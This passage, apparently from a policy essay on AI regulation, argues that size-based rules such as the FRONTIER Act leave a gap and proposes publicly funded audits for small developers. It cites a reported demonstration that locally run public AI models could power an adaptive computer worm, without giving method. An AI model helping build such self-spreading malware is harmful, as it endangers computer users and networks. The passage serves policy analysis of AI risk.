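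Requirements that depend on a developer's size, as in the FRONTIER Act, answer much of this objection. They also leave a gap, since danger doesn't always rise with revenue. Matias and Zhang report that in June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available AI models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. A small developer with a dangerous model may need an inspection as much as a large one does, and the public could pay for it from the fund that pays the other auditors.
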